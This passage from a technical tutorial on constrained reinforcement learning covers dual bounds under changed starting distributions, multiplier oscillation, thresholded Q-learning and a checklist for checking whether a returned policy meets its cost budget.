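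C = 1 + 2(1 − q)p_A + 2q p_B

R = 4(1 − q)p_A + 10q p_B.

Risk at B still yields more reward per unit of cost, so the agent takes as much of it as the budget of 2 allows before taking any at A. The last two columns of the table show the results if the agent keeps the policy for q = 0.5.

| q | Optimal p_A | Optimal p_B | Best R | C of old policy | R of old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
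| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.625 | 5 | 2.6 | 8 |

At q = 0.8, always taking the risk at B adds 1.6 to the unavoidable cost of 1, which puts the total 0.6 over budget. The agent can therefore take the risk only 1/1.6 = 0.625 of the time. A designer who kept the old policy would see the reward rise to 8 and might not notice that the cost had exceeded the budget.

Tercan and Ozay give three bounds on how far the best reward can move when the starting distribution does. The simplest extends the dual bound for changed budgets. Like d, μ appears only in the dual objective, so a dual solution for one μ is still feasible for any other. If W and λ solve the dual for the old distribution, the best reward from a new distribution μ′ is at most

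Σ μ′(s)W(s) + λd.

When the agent begins at A or B with a budget of 1, the optimal multipliers at q = 0.5 range from 2 to 5. With λ = 5, W(A) and W(B) are both 0, and the bound is 5 for every q. With λ = 2, W(A) is 0 and W(B) is 6, so the bound is 2 + 6q. At q = 0.8, the λ = 5 bound is exact and the λ = 2 bound is 6.8. At q = 0.2, the λ = 2 bound is exact, at 3.2, and the λ = 5 bound is still 5. A solver returns only one multiplier, so the quality of the bound at other values of q depends on which one it returns. Computing both ends of the interval is worthwhile here because the smaller of the two bounds equals the best reward at every q.

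The best reward is a concave function of the starting distribution, so it is at least the average of the best rewards from each state alone. For q = 0.5, this lower bound is the average of 2 and 5, or 3.5. The agent earned the same amount with a separate limit of 1 in each state, so not sharing the budget lowers the reward from 5 to 3.5. Concavity also gives an upper bound, which is 6.8 at q = 0.8. Computing these bounds requires solving a constrained problem for each state and one for the uniform distribution.

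The third bound comes from the theory of perturbed linear programs and is proportional to the distance between the two distributions. It bounds the value from below as well as above, and requires solving only one problem. But it uses the inverse of a matrix built from the non-zero entries of the optimal solution, and that matrix has no inverse at a degenerate optimum, such as the running example's at a budget of 2.

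Tercan and Ozay tested the upper bounds on 100 random problems with 100 states, three actions and two constraints. They solved each problem for a uniform starting distribution and then moved to others. The table gives the median gap between each bound and the true best reward, as a percentage of that reward. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of states.

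| Total variation distance from uniform | Dual | Perturbation | Concavity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.014 | 1.988 | 9.006 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.048 | 3.692 | 18.703 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.297 | 9.108 | 61.241 |

The dual bound is by far the tightest, but it may be tighter on random problems than on the running example, where a poorly chosen multiplier made it 36% too high.

A bound on the best reward does not show whether an existing policy stays within budget, but this is easy to check separately because a fixed policy's expected cost is linear in the starting distribution. Tercan and Ozay combine the bound with this check to find the starting distributions from which a policy meets every constraint and comes within a chosen amount of the best reward.

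One test used a simulated pendulum that hangs partly in water, with limits on energy use and time spent submerged. Optimal policies were computed for a start near the top, a start near the bottom and a uniform start, and each was tested on 100 random starting distributions. The policies met both constraints and came within 0.01 of the best reward on 33%, 1% and 51% of the random distributions, respectively. The dual bound gave 26%, 1% and 51%, and took 0.03 seconds instead of about 16 minutes.

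The policy for a start near the top usually failed by using too much energy. A pendulum that starts upright needs little torque to stay there, so the policy could waste energy in other positions with almost no effect on its expected energy use. When the pendulum started in those positions, the waste had a much larger effect. A safety budget has the same weakness, because it hardly restrains an agent in states the agent rarely reaches from the assumed start.

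Testing a few extreme starting distributions can miss a loss of reward. A fixed policy's reward is linear in the starting distribution, but the best reward is concave, so the gap can be widest between the extremes. The policy that takes the risk half the time at both A and B has no gap at q = 0 or q = 1, but a gap of 1.5 at q = 0.5. The dual bound avoids this problem because it is also linear. If it shows that the gap is at most some amount at each extreme distribution, the gap is at most that amount for every mixture of them. Tercan and Ozay used this to show that the pendulum policy computed for a start near the top had a gap of at most 0.29 over all mixtures of three distributions. Sampling the mixtures directly found a gap of 0.24.

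## Choosing a solution method and checking its result

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can solve either formulation with linear programs. Other methods are needed when the model is too large to write out in full or the probabilities are unknown. Heuristic search builds only the part of the model needed to solve the problem from a given start state. Multiplier learners adjust a weight λ on cost until the agent's cost matches the budget. Thresholded Q-learning filters the actions in each state.

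| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Full linear program | transition probabilities for all states | an optimal policy for the given start |
| Heuristic search | transition probabilities, optimistic cost estimates | the same, but only for states that the policy reaches |
| Multiplier learner, last policy | experience or a simulator | nothing, unless the method adds special terms |
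| Multiplier learner, average | the same, and a record of past policies | nearly optimal reward at nearly the budgeted cost |
| Thresholded Q-learning | experience or a simulator | nothing in general |

### Solving or searching a known model

In Geibel's 2006 comparison on random MDPs, a weighted method did nearly as well as the linear program over 20 runs. The weighted method maximises ξ times the reward minus (1 − ξ) times the cost, which is equivalent to a penalty of λ = (1 − ξ)/ξ per unit of cost, and tries different values of ξ until the policy meets the constraint. In these MDPs, each action could lead to about a quarter of the states, and its cost was usually within 1 of its reward, so actions with higher rewards tended to have higher costs.

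The close result surprised Geibel, because the weighted method can return only deterministic policies. But the program's solutions rarely randomised, probably because an optimal vertex with one budget randomises in at most one state. A model with dozens of states also tends to have many corners on its best-reward curve, so some deterministic policy often costs only slightly less than the budget. Geibel notes that one can construct problems where the program does better, and the running example with d = 1.5 is one.

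The weighted method is slower than the program, but it also works when the transition probabilities are unknown.

For large known models, Miura and colleagues use heuristic search to solve each constrained problem in a ranked sequence. The search starts with a small part of the model around the start state. It treats the states at the edge of this part as endpoints and gives each an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. It solves a linear program for this partial model, adds the successors of any edge states that the solution reaches, and repeats. When the solution no longer reaches the edge, it is optimal for the whole model, because the linear program found nothing better even with estimates that never overstate the cost of the unexplored alternatives.

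The search explores less when its estimates are better. The first problem in the sequence has no budget, so a faster standard search can solve it, and Miura and colleagues reuse that search's cost estimates in the later problems. The next table gives planning times in seconds on their three racetracks with a slack of 0.1.

| Track | States in the model | Full program | Basic search | Search reusing estimates |
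|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 74,636 | 362 | 23 | 26 |
| sym | 61,862 | 58 | 379 | 45 |
| track1 | 14,270 | 54 | 160 | 53 |

On the first track, both searches generated at most about a twentieth of the states. On the third, they generated about half, and the basic search took three times as long as the full program because it solves a new linear program after every expansion.

Search did far better on the rescue problem, which has tens of millions of states. The full linear program solved none of the instances on the larger grid within an hour and 2 GB of memory. The searches solved between 17 and 28 of the 30 instances in each setting, typically generating a few thousand states. These times date from 2022, but the reason for the difference is still that a program over the whole model needs a variable for every state-action pair, including those no sensible policy would reach.

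### What a deterministic policy costs

All of these solvers may return a randomised policy. Finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard for constrained problems, as the reduction from Hamiltonian cycles showed. Miura and colleagues credit Pineda and colleagues with the same result for rankings with slack. The problem is just as hard for thresholded rankings, because they have the same optimal deterministic policies as the constrained problem whenever some deterministic policy meets the threshold. But strict rankings in finite discounted models always have a deterministic optimal policy that is easy to compute.

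There is a quick way to get a feasible deterministic policy, though not always the best one. If the program's solution randomises between two actions in one state, always taking one of them gives a policy that costs at least d, and always taking the other gives one that costs at most d. Both maximise R − λC, so keeping the cheaper policy, with cost C₁, loses exactly

λ(d − C₁)

compared with the randomised optimum. In the running example with d = 1.9, this is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, the whole reward. Raising the budget to 2 would allow a deterministic policy that earns 5, so a designer with some freedom over the budget should check the nearest corner before giving up randomisation.

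The shortcut misses deterministic policies that lie below the curve. For example, among the cautious, moderate and bold policies, with a budget of 3, it selects the cautious one, which earns 1, even though the moderate one earns 4. Finding such policies is the hard part, and *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) addresses this for agents that learn from experience.

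### Why a multiplier learner's last policy can break the budget

A multiplier learner trains a policy on the penalised reward r − λc, measures its cost and then updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where η is a step size. The price rises when the agent overspends and falls when it underspends. At a corner of the best-reward curve, this can settle on the right policy. With d = 2 in the running example, any λ strictly between 2 and 5 gives a policy that costs exactly 2, so the price stops moving once it is in that interval.

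On a straight stretch, the policy never converges. Suppose the budget is d = 1.5, the step size is η = 0.4, and the multiplier has reached 4.9. The agent then takes the risk at B, which has a cost of 2, and the multiplier rises to 5.1. Now the agent takes no risks, which has a cost of 1, and the multiplier falls back to 4.9. The two policies keep alternating. Their average cost of 1.5 and average reward of 2.5 are optimal, but the last policy either exceeds the budget by 0.5 or has zero reward. Smaller steps keep the multiplier closer to 5, but the agent still alternates between the same two policies.

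*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two requirements, in which an agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much time as possible at the base. Choosing each available action half the time is optimal. Now suppose Lagrange multipliers combine the objective and the two requirements into one reward. If staying in either region is worth more than being at the base, the agent stays in the more valuable region forever. If both are worth less, it spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little to give each region a third. When all three are worth the same, every policy is optimal for the combined reward, so the correct multipliers don't determine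 which policy to use.

The swings also occur in learners that improve the policy gradually instead of solving each penalised problem. In a simulation of the same task, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found that such a learner took about 8,000 rounds to change its policy after the penalty weight crossed the critical value. The weight kept rising during those rounds, which made the temporary violations larger.

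### Averaging policies or carrying the price along

One remedy is to store every policy and draw one at random before each task. In the running example, choosing between the two alternating policies with equal probability gives an expected cost of 1.5. Drawing only once and deploying that policy permanently would leave a 50% chance of an expected cost of 2 on every task.

Another remedy is to average the occupancy measures and recover a single policy from the result. At B, the two policies take the risk ½ and 0 times on average, which gives ¼, so the recovered policy takes the risk half the time. Averaging the action probabilities gives the same answer here, but it fails when the agent's choices affect how often it visits a state, as with the robot arm. Averaging is harder still with neural networks, because averaging their parameters does not average their policies.

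In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) average occupancy measures and tighten the budget slightly during training to offset learning errors. They tested this on a queue with room for five customers, where the agent controlled the service and arrival rates under two constraints. Averaged over 200 simulations, the tightened version met both constraints with room to spare and earned about the same reward as the untightened one. Their guarantee of zero violation also holds only on average over training runs, so the policy from any one run may still exceed the budget.

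The slope of the best-reward curve gives the reward lost per unit of margin. In the running example, tightening d from 1.5 to 1.4 lowers the best reward by 0.5. At d = C_min, the constraint cannot be tightened further.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep updating λ after training. They treat λ as part of the state and train one policy for all its values. λ tracks how far the agent has fallen short of each requirement, and the agent switches behaviour when the shortfall grows large enough. Assuming that training finds the best policy for each value of λ, they prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1 and that the average reward is within an amount proportional to η of the optimum. In a test with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

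In the running example, an agent that carried λ from one task to the next could alternate between expected costs of 1 and 2. That would be acceptable if the budget is a limit on a fleet's average accident rate, but not if each passenger has been promised that the expected cost of their own trip is at most 1.5.

### Learners whose last policy converges

Recent research aims for a final policy that can be used without averaging. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a choice between two options. The first earns a reward of 1, and the second adds 1 to a constraint signal that must average at least 0.7, so the optimal policy chooses them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. A standard multiplier learner from 2020 oscillates around this policy, while the paper's method converges to it.

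Their method adds a bonus for entropy, which makes the policy change smoothly with the price. In the running example, the agent's probability of taking the risk at B becomes

p_B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(10 − 2λ)/τ))

where τ is the weight of the bonus. Instead of jumping from 1 to 0 as λ passes 5, p_B falls gradually, and λ can settle where the cost is exactly 1.5. The bonus also makes the agent take a little risk at A, where it is less profitable. With τ = 1, the final probabilities are about 0.002 at A and 0.498 at B, for a reward of 2.49 instead of 2.5. A smaller τ reduces this loss, but the policy then reacts more sharply to the price, so the price has to move in smaller steps.

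A second term pulls the multiplier λ towards zero, which speeds up convergence but leaves a small constraint violation. If the term has weight m, λ settles where C − d = mλ, so with m = 0.01 and λ near 5 the final policy is about 0.05 over budget. Training with a slightly tighter budget would correct this.

Lu and colleagues compare guarantees by how many policy updates a method may need to reduce its error to ε. The table, which ignores logarithmic factors, covers two versions of their own method, the entropy method of Ding and colleagues, and a 2024 method by Müller and colleagues.

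| Method | Updates grow as | Factor for halving the error | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 1/ε⁶ | 64 | one constraint; every state must be a possible start |
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 | tasks of fixed length |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per price | 1/ε³·⁵ | 11 | an accurate first policy |
| Lu and colleagues, nearly optimal policy at each price | 1/ε² | 4 | many policy updates per price |

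These are upper limits on the work, not typical running times. Lu and colleagues also compared their one-update version with five other methods on two gridworlds with 21 and 25 states, and it converged without oscillating. For each method, they tried a range of settings and, among those that met the constraint, kept the one with the smallest gap to the optimum. A designer with a new problem can't tune this way because the optimum is unknown. When the model is known, a linear program can easily solve problems of this size.

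The approaches of Calvo-Fullana et al., Bai et al. and Lu et al. all assume Slater's condition, so their guarantees do not cover a strict ranking. Adding a small slack to C_min restores the condition.

### Thresholded Q-learning and its successors

Q-learning uses experience to estimate the total reward from taking each action in each state and acting optimally afterwards. Thresholded Q-learning keeps a separate table of these estimates for each objective. In each state, the agent keeps the actions whose estimate for the first objective reaches the threshold, then compares them on the next objective. Researchers still use this rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) includes a version that chooses the best available action when none reaches the threshold, and acknowledges that the choice of threshold "may be somewhat arbitrary".

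More seriously, the rule may not solve the thresholded objective. Ordinary Q-learning relies on an equation that links the best value of a state to the best values of the states that follow, and Tercan and Prabhu point out that this equation doesn't hold for thresholded rankings. Vamplew and colleagues had earlier found that the method fails when the thresholded objective includes rewards earned along the way, because it doesn't account for the rewards the agent has already received.

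Tercan and Prabhu describe another failure in a common kind of task, where the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles on the way. Suppose γ = 0.9 and reaching the goal earns 1. An action that enters the goal has a value of 1, and an action that leaves the agent n steps away has a value of 0.9ⁿ. With a threshold of 1, only the final step passes, so everywhere else the agent takes the fastest route and ignores the bad tiles. With a threshold of 0.5, every action that leaves the agent within six steps of the goal passes, including walking into a wall, so the agent may never arrive.

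Their alternative adjusts the policy's parameters directly, using returns from the start state. It improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, in a direction chosen to avoid lowering the objectives ranked above it. A safety angle Δ keeps this direction further from any that would lower those higher-ranked objectives.

In a maze task that ranked avoiding bad tiles above speed, seven of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of 100 test episodes. In the goal-first task, four of ten did. In a third test, the agent made five left-or-right choices to reach one of 32 fruits, each with six nutrients. With a suitable Δ, the new method found the right fruit, but thresholded Q-learning and a version with Δ = 0 did not. The method can therefore solve problems on which thresholded Q-learning fails, but a designer should expect to train it several times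 and test each result.

Later work has tried to make such learners easier to use. According to *LPPG-RL* (2025), the method of Tercan and Prabhu needs thresholds matched to the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. LPPG-RL replaces this tuning with a sequence of projections and a procedure that balances progress between the objectives. For known models, *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) optimises one objective at a time and keeps only the actions within a tolerance of the best in each state. It also allows an objective to be the highest cost in a run instead of the total, in which case the state has to record the highest cost so far. The method suits a strict ranking, but a large tolerance would bring back the problems of applying slack state by state. In 2025, Shakerinava and colleagues still called lexicographic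 optimisation challenging.

### Comparing lexicographic and constrained learners

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* presents learning algorithms for strictly ranked objectives. One is a form of Q-learning that keeps the actions in each state whose values are within a tolerance of the best. The paper proves that it converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the tolerance is smaller than every difference between the values of two actions. Read literally, this condition rules out exact ties, the only cases where the second objective matters, so it presumably applies only to actions whose values differ. Nobody knows these differences before training. For any tolerance, the eventual loss on the first objective is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, so a tolerance of 0.01 at γ = 0.99 allows a loss of up to 1.

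Two other learners use policy gradients and multipliers to keep each earlier objective within a tolerance of its best value so far. The tolerance shrinks during training and is meant to ensure that some policy is strictly within the limit.

The researchers compared these learners with three constrained ones in three simulations, running each learner ten times per simulation:

- In a pole-balancing task with a cost for leaving a safe region, most learners became fairly safe. Of these, lexicographic Q-learning earned the most reward, and the two lexicographic policy-gradient learners earned the least because they reduced cost more aggressively.
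- In a gridworld with unsafe squares and random movements, lexicographic Q-learning was the safest but earned nothing. The lexicographic policy-gradient learners earned the most, with about the same safety as two of the constrained learners.
- At a busy road intersection, every learner had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, though all of them increased their reward.

The learners were solving different problems, so these results don't show which kind is the better solver. According to the paper, their final policies will generally differ. In the running example with d = 1.5, a strict learner that earns 0 and a constrained learner that earns 2.5 have both succeeded. A fair test would give the constrained learners a budget of C_min or the lexicographic learners a threshold.

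The paper describes the result at the intersection as failing gracefully, because the lexicographic learners went on to improve the second objective. For a designer who ranks safety first, the result is a warning that rising reward can look like progress even when the agent is no safer than one acting at random.

### A checklist for a returned policy

The following checks apply to a policy from any solver. Their order matters because failing an early check can make the results of later ones meaningless.

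1. Compare C with the effective budget, max(d, C_min). If C is higher, the policy is not optimal for either formulation. The solver may have returned the last policy of an oscillating learner, applied the threshold state by state or used too loose a tolerance. If C is below C_min, the calculation is wrong or the two numbers come from different models. When d is below C_min, a cost of C_min is correct, but the safety target is out of reach. If C comes from simulation, allow for sampling error. In the running example with d = 1.5, estimating the optimal policy's cost to within about 0.01 takes some 30,000 runs.

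2. Compare R with the dual bound, which for any λ ≥ 0 is the highest value of R − λC plus λ times the effective budget. At d = 1.5 and λ = 4.9, the bound is 2.55, so a feasible policy that earns 2.49 is at most 0.06 short of the best reward. If R is above the bound, the policy is over budget or one of the values is wrong. If R is well below it, try other values of λ before blaming the policy, because a poor λ gives a loose bound. A gap that remains at the best λ means that the policy is suboptimal, unless the designer has ruled out randomisation. A learner's estimate of the penalised optimum may be too low, in which case it doesn't give a valid bound.

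3. Check the multiplier against the spending. If λ is positive and the policy leaves some of the budget unspent, the policy and the multiplier can't both be optimal, again assuming that randomisation is allowed. If λ keeps rising or stays at a maximum set by the software, the budget is probably below C_min. With d = 0.5 in the running example, every policy overspends by at least 0.5, so the price never stops rising. If λ settles but the policy keeps switching, the budget is on a straight stretch and the solution has to mix policies.

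4. Measure the spread of the optimal set by minimising and maximising the cost, and any other quantity that matters, over it. A wide range doesn't mean that the solver failed, but it does mean that the objective needs a further tie-break. If the returned policy costs more than the minimum, it causes harm that brings no reward, as the reckless action did.

5. Confirm the starting distribution. Simulations often start the agent in a random state, as Lu and colleagues' gridworlds do, while a real robot may always start in the same place. If the two formulations used different starting distributions, any difference between their policies may come from that alone, and the comparison has to be repeated. If the agent will start somewhere else in use, recompute C from there. A policy that fails this check may be a correct solution for the start it was given, but the designer has to solve the problem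 again for the real one.
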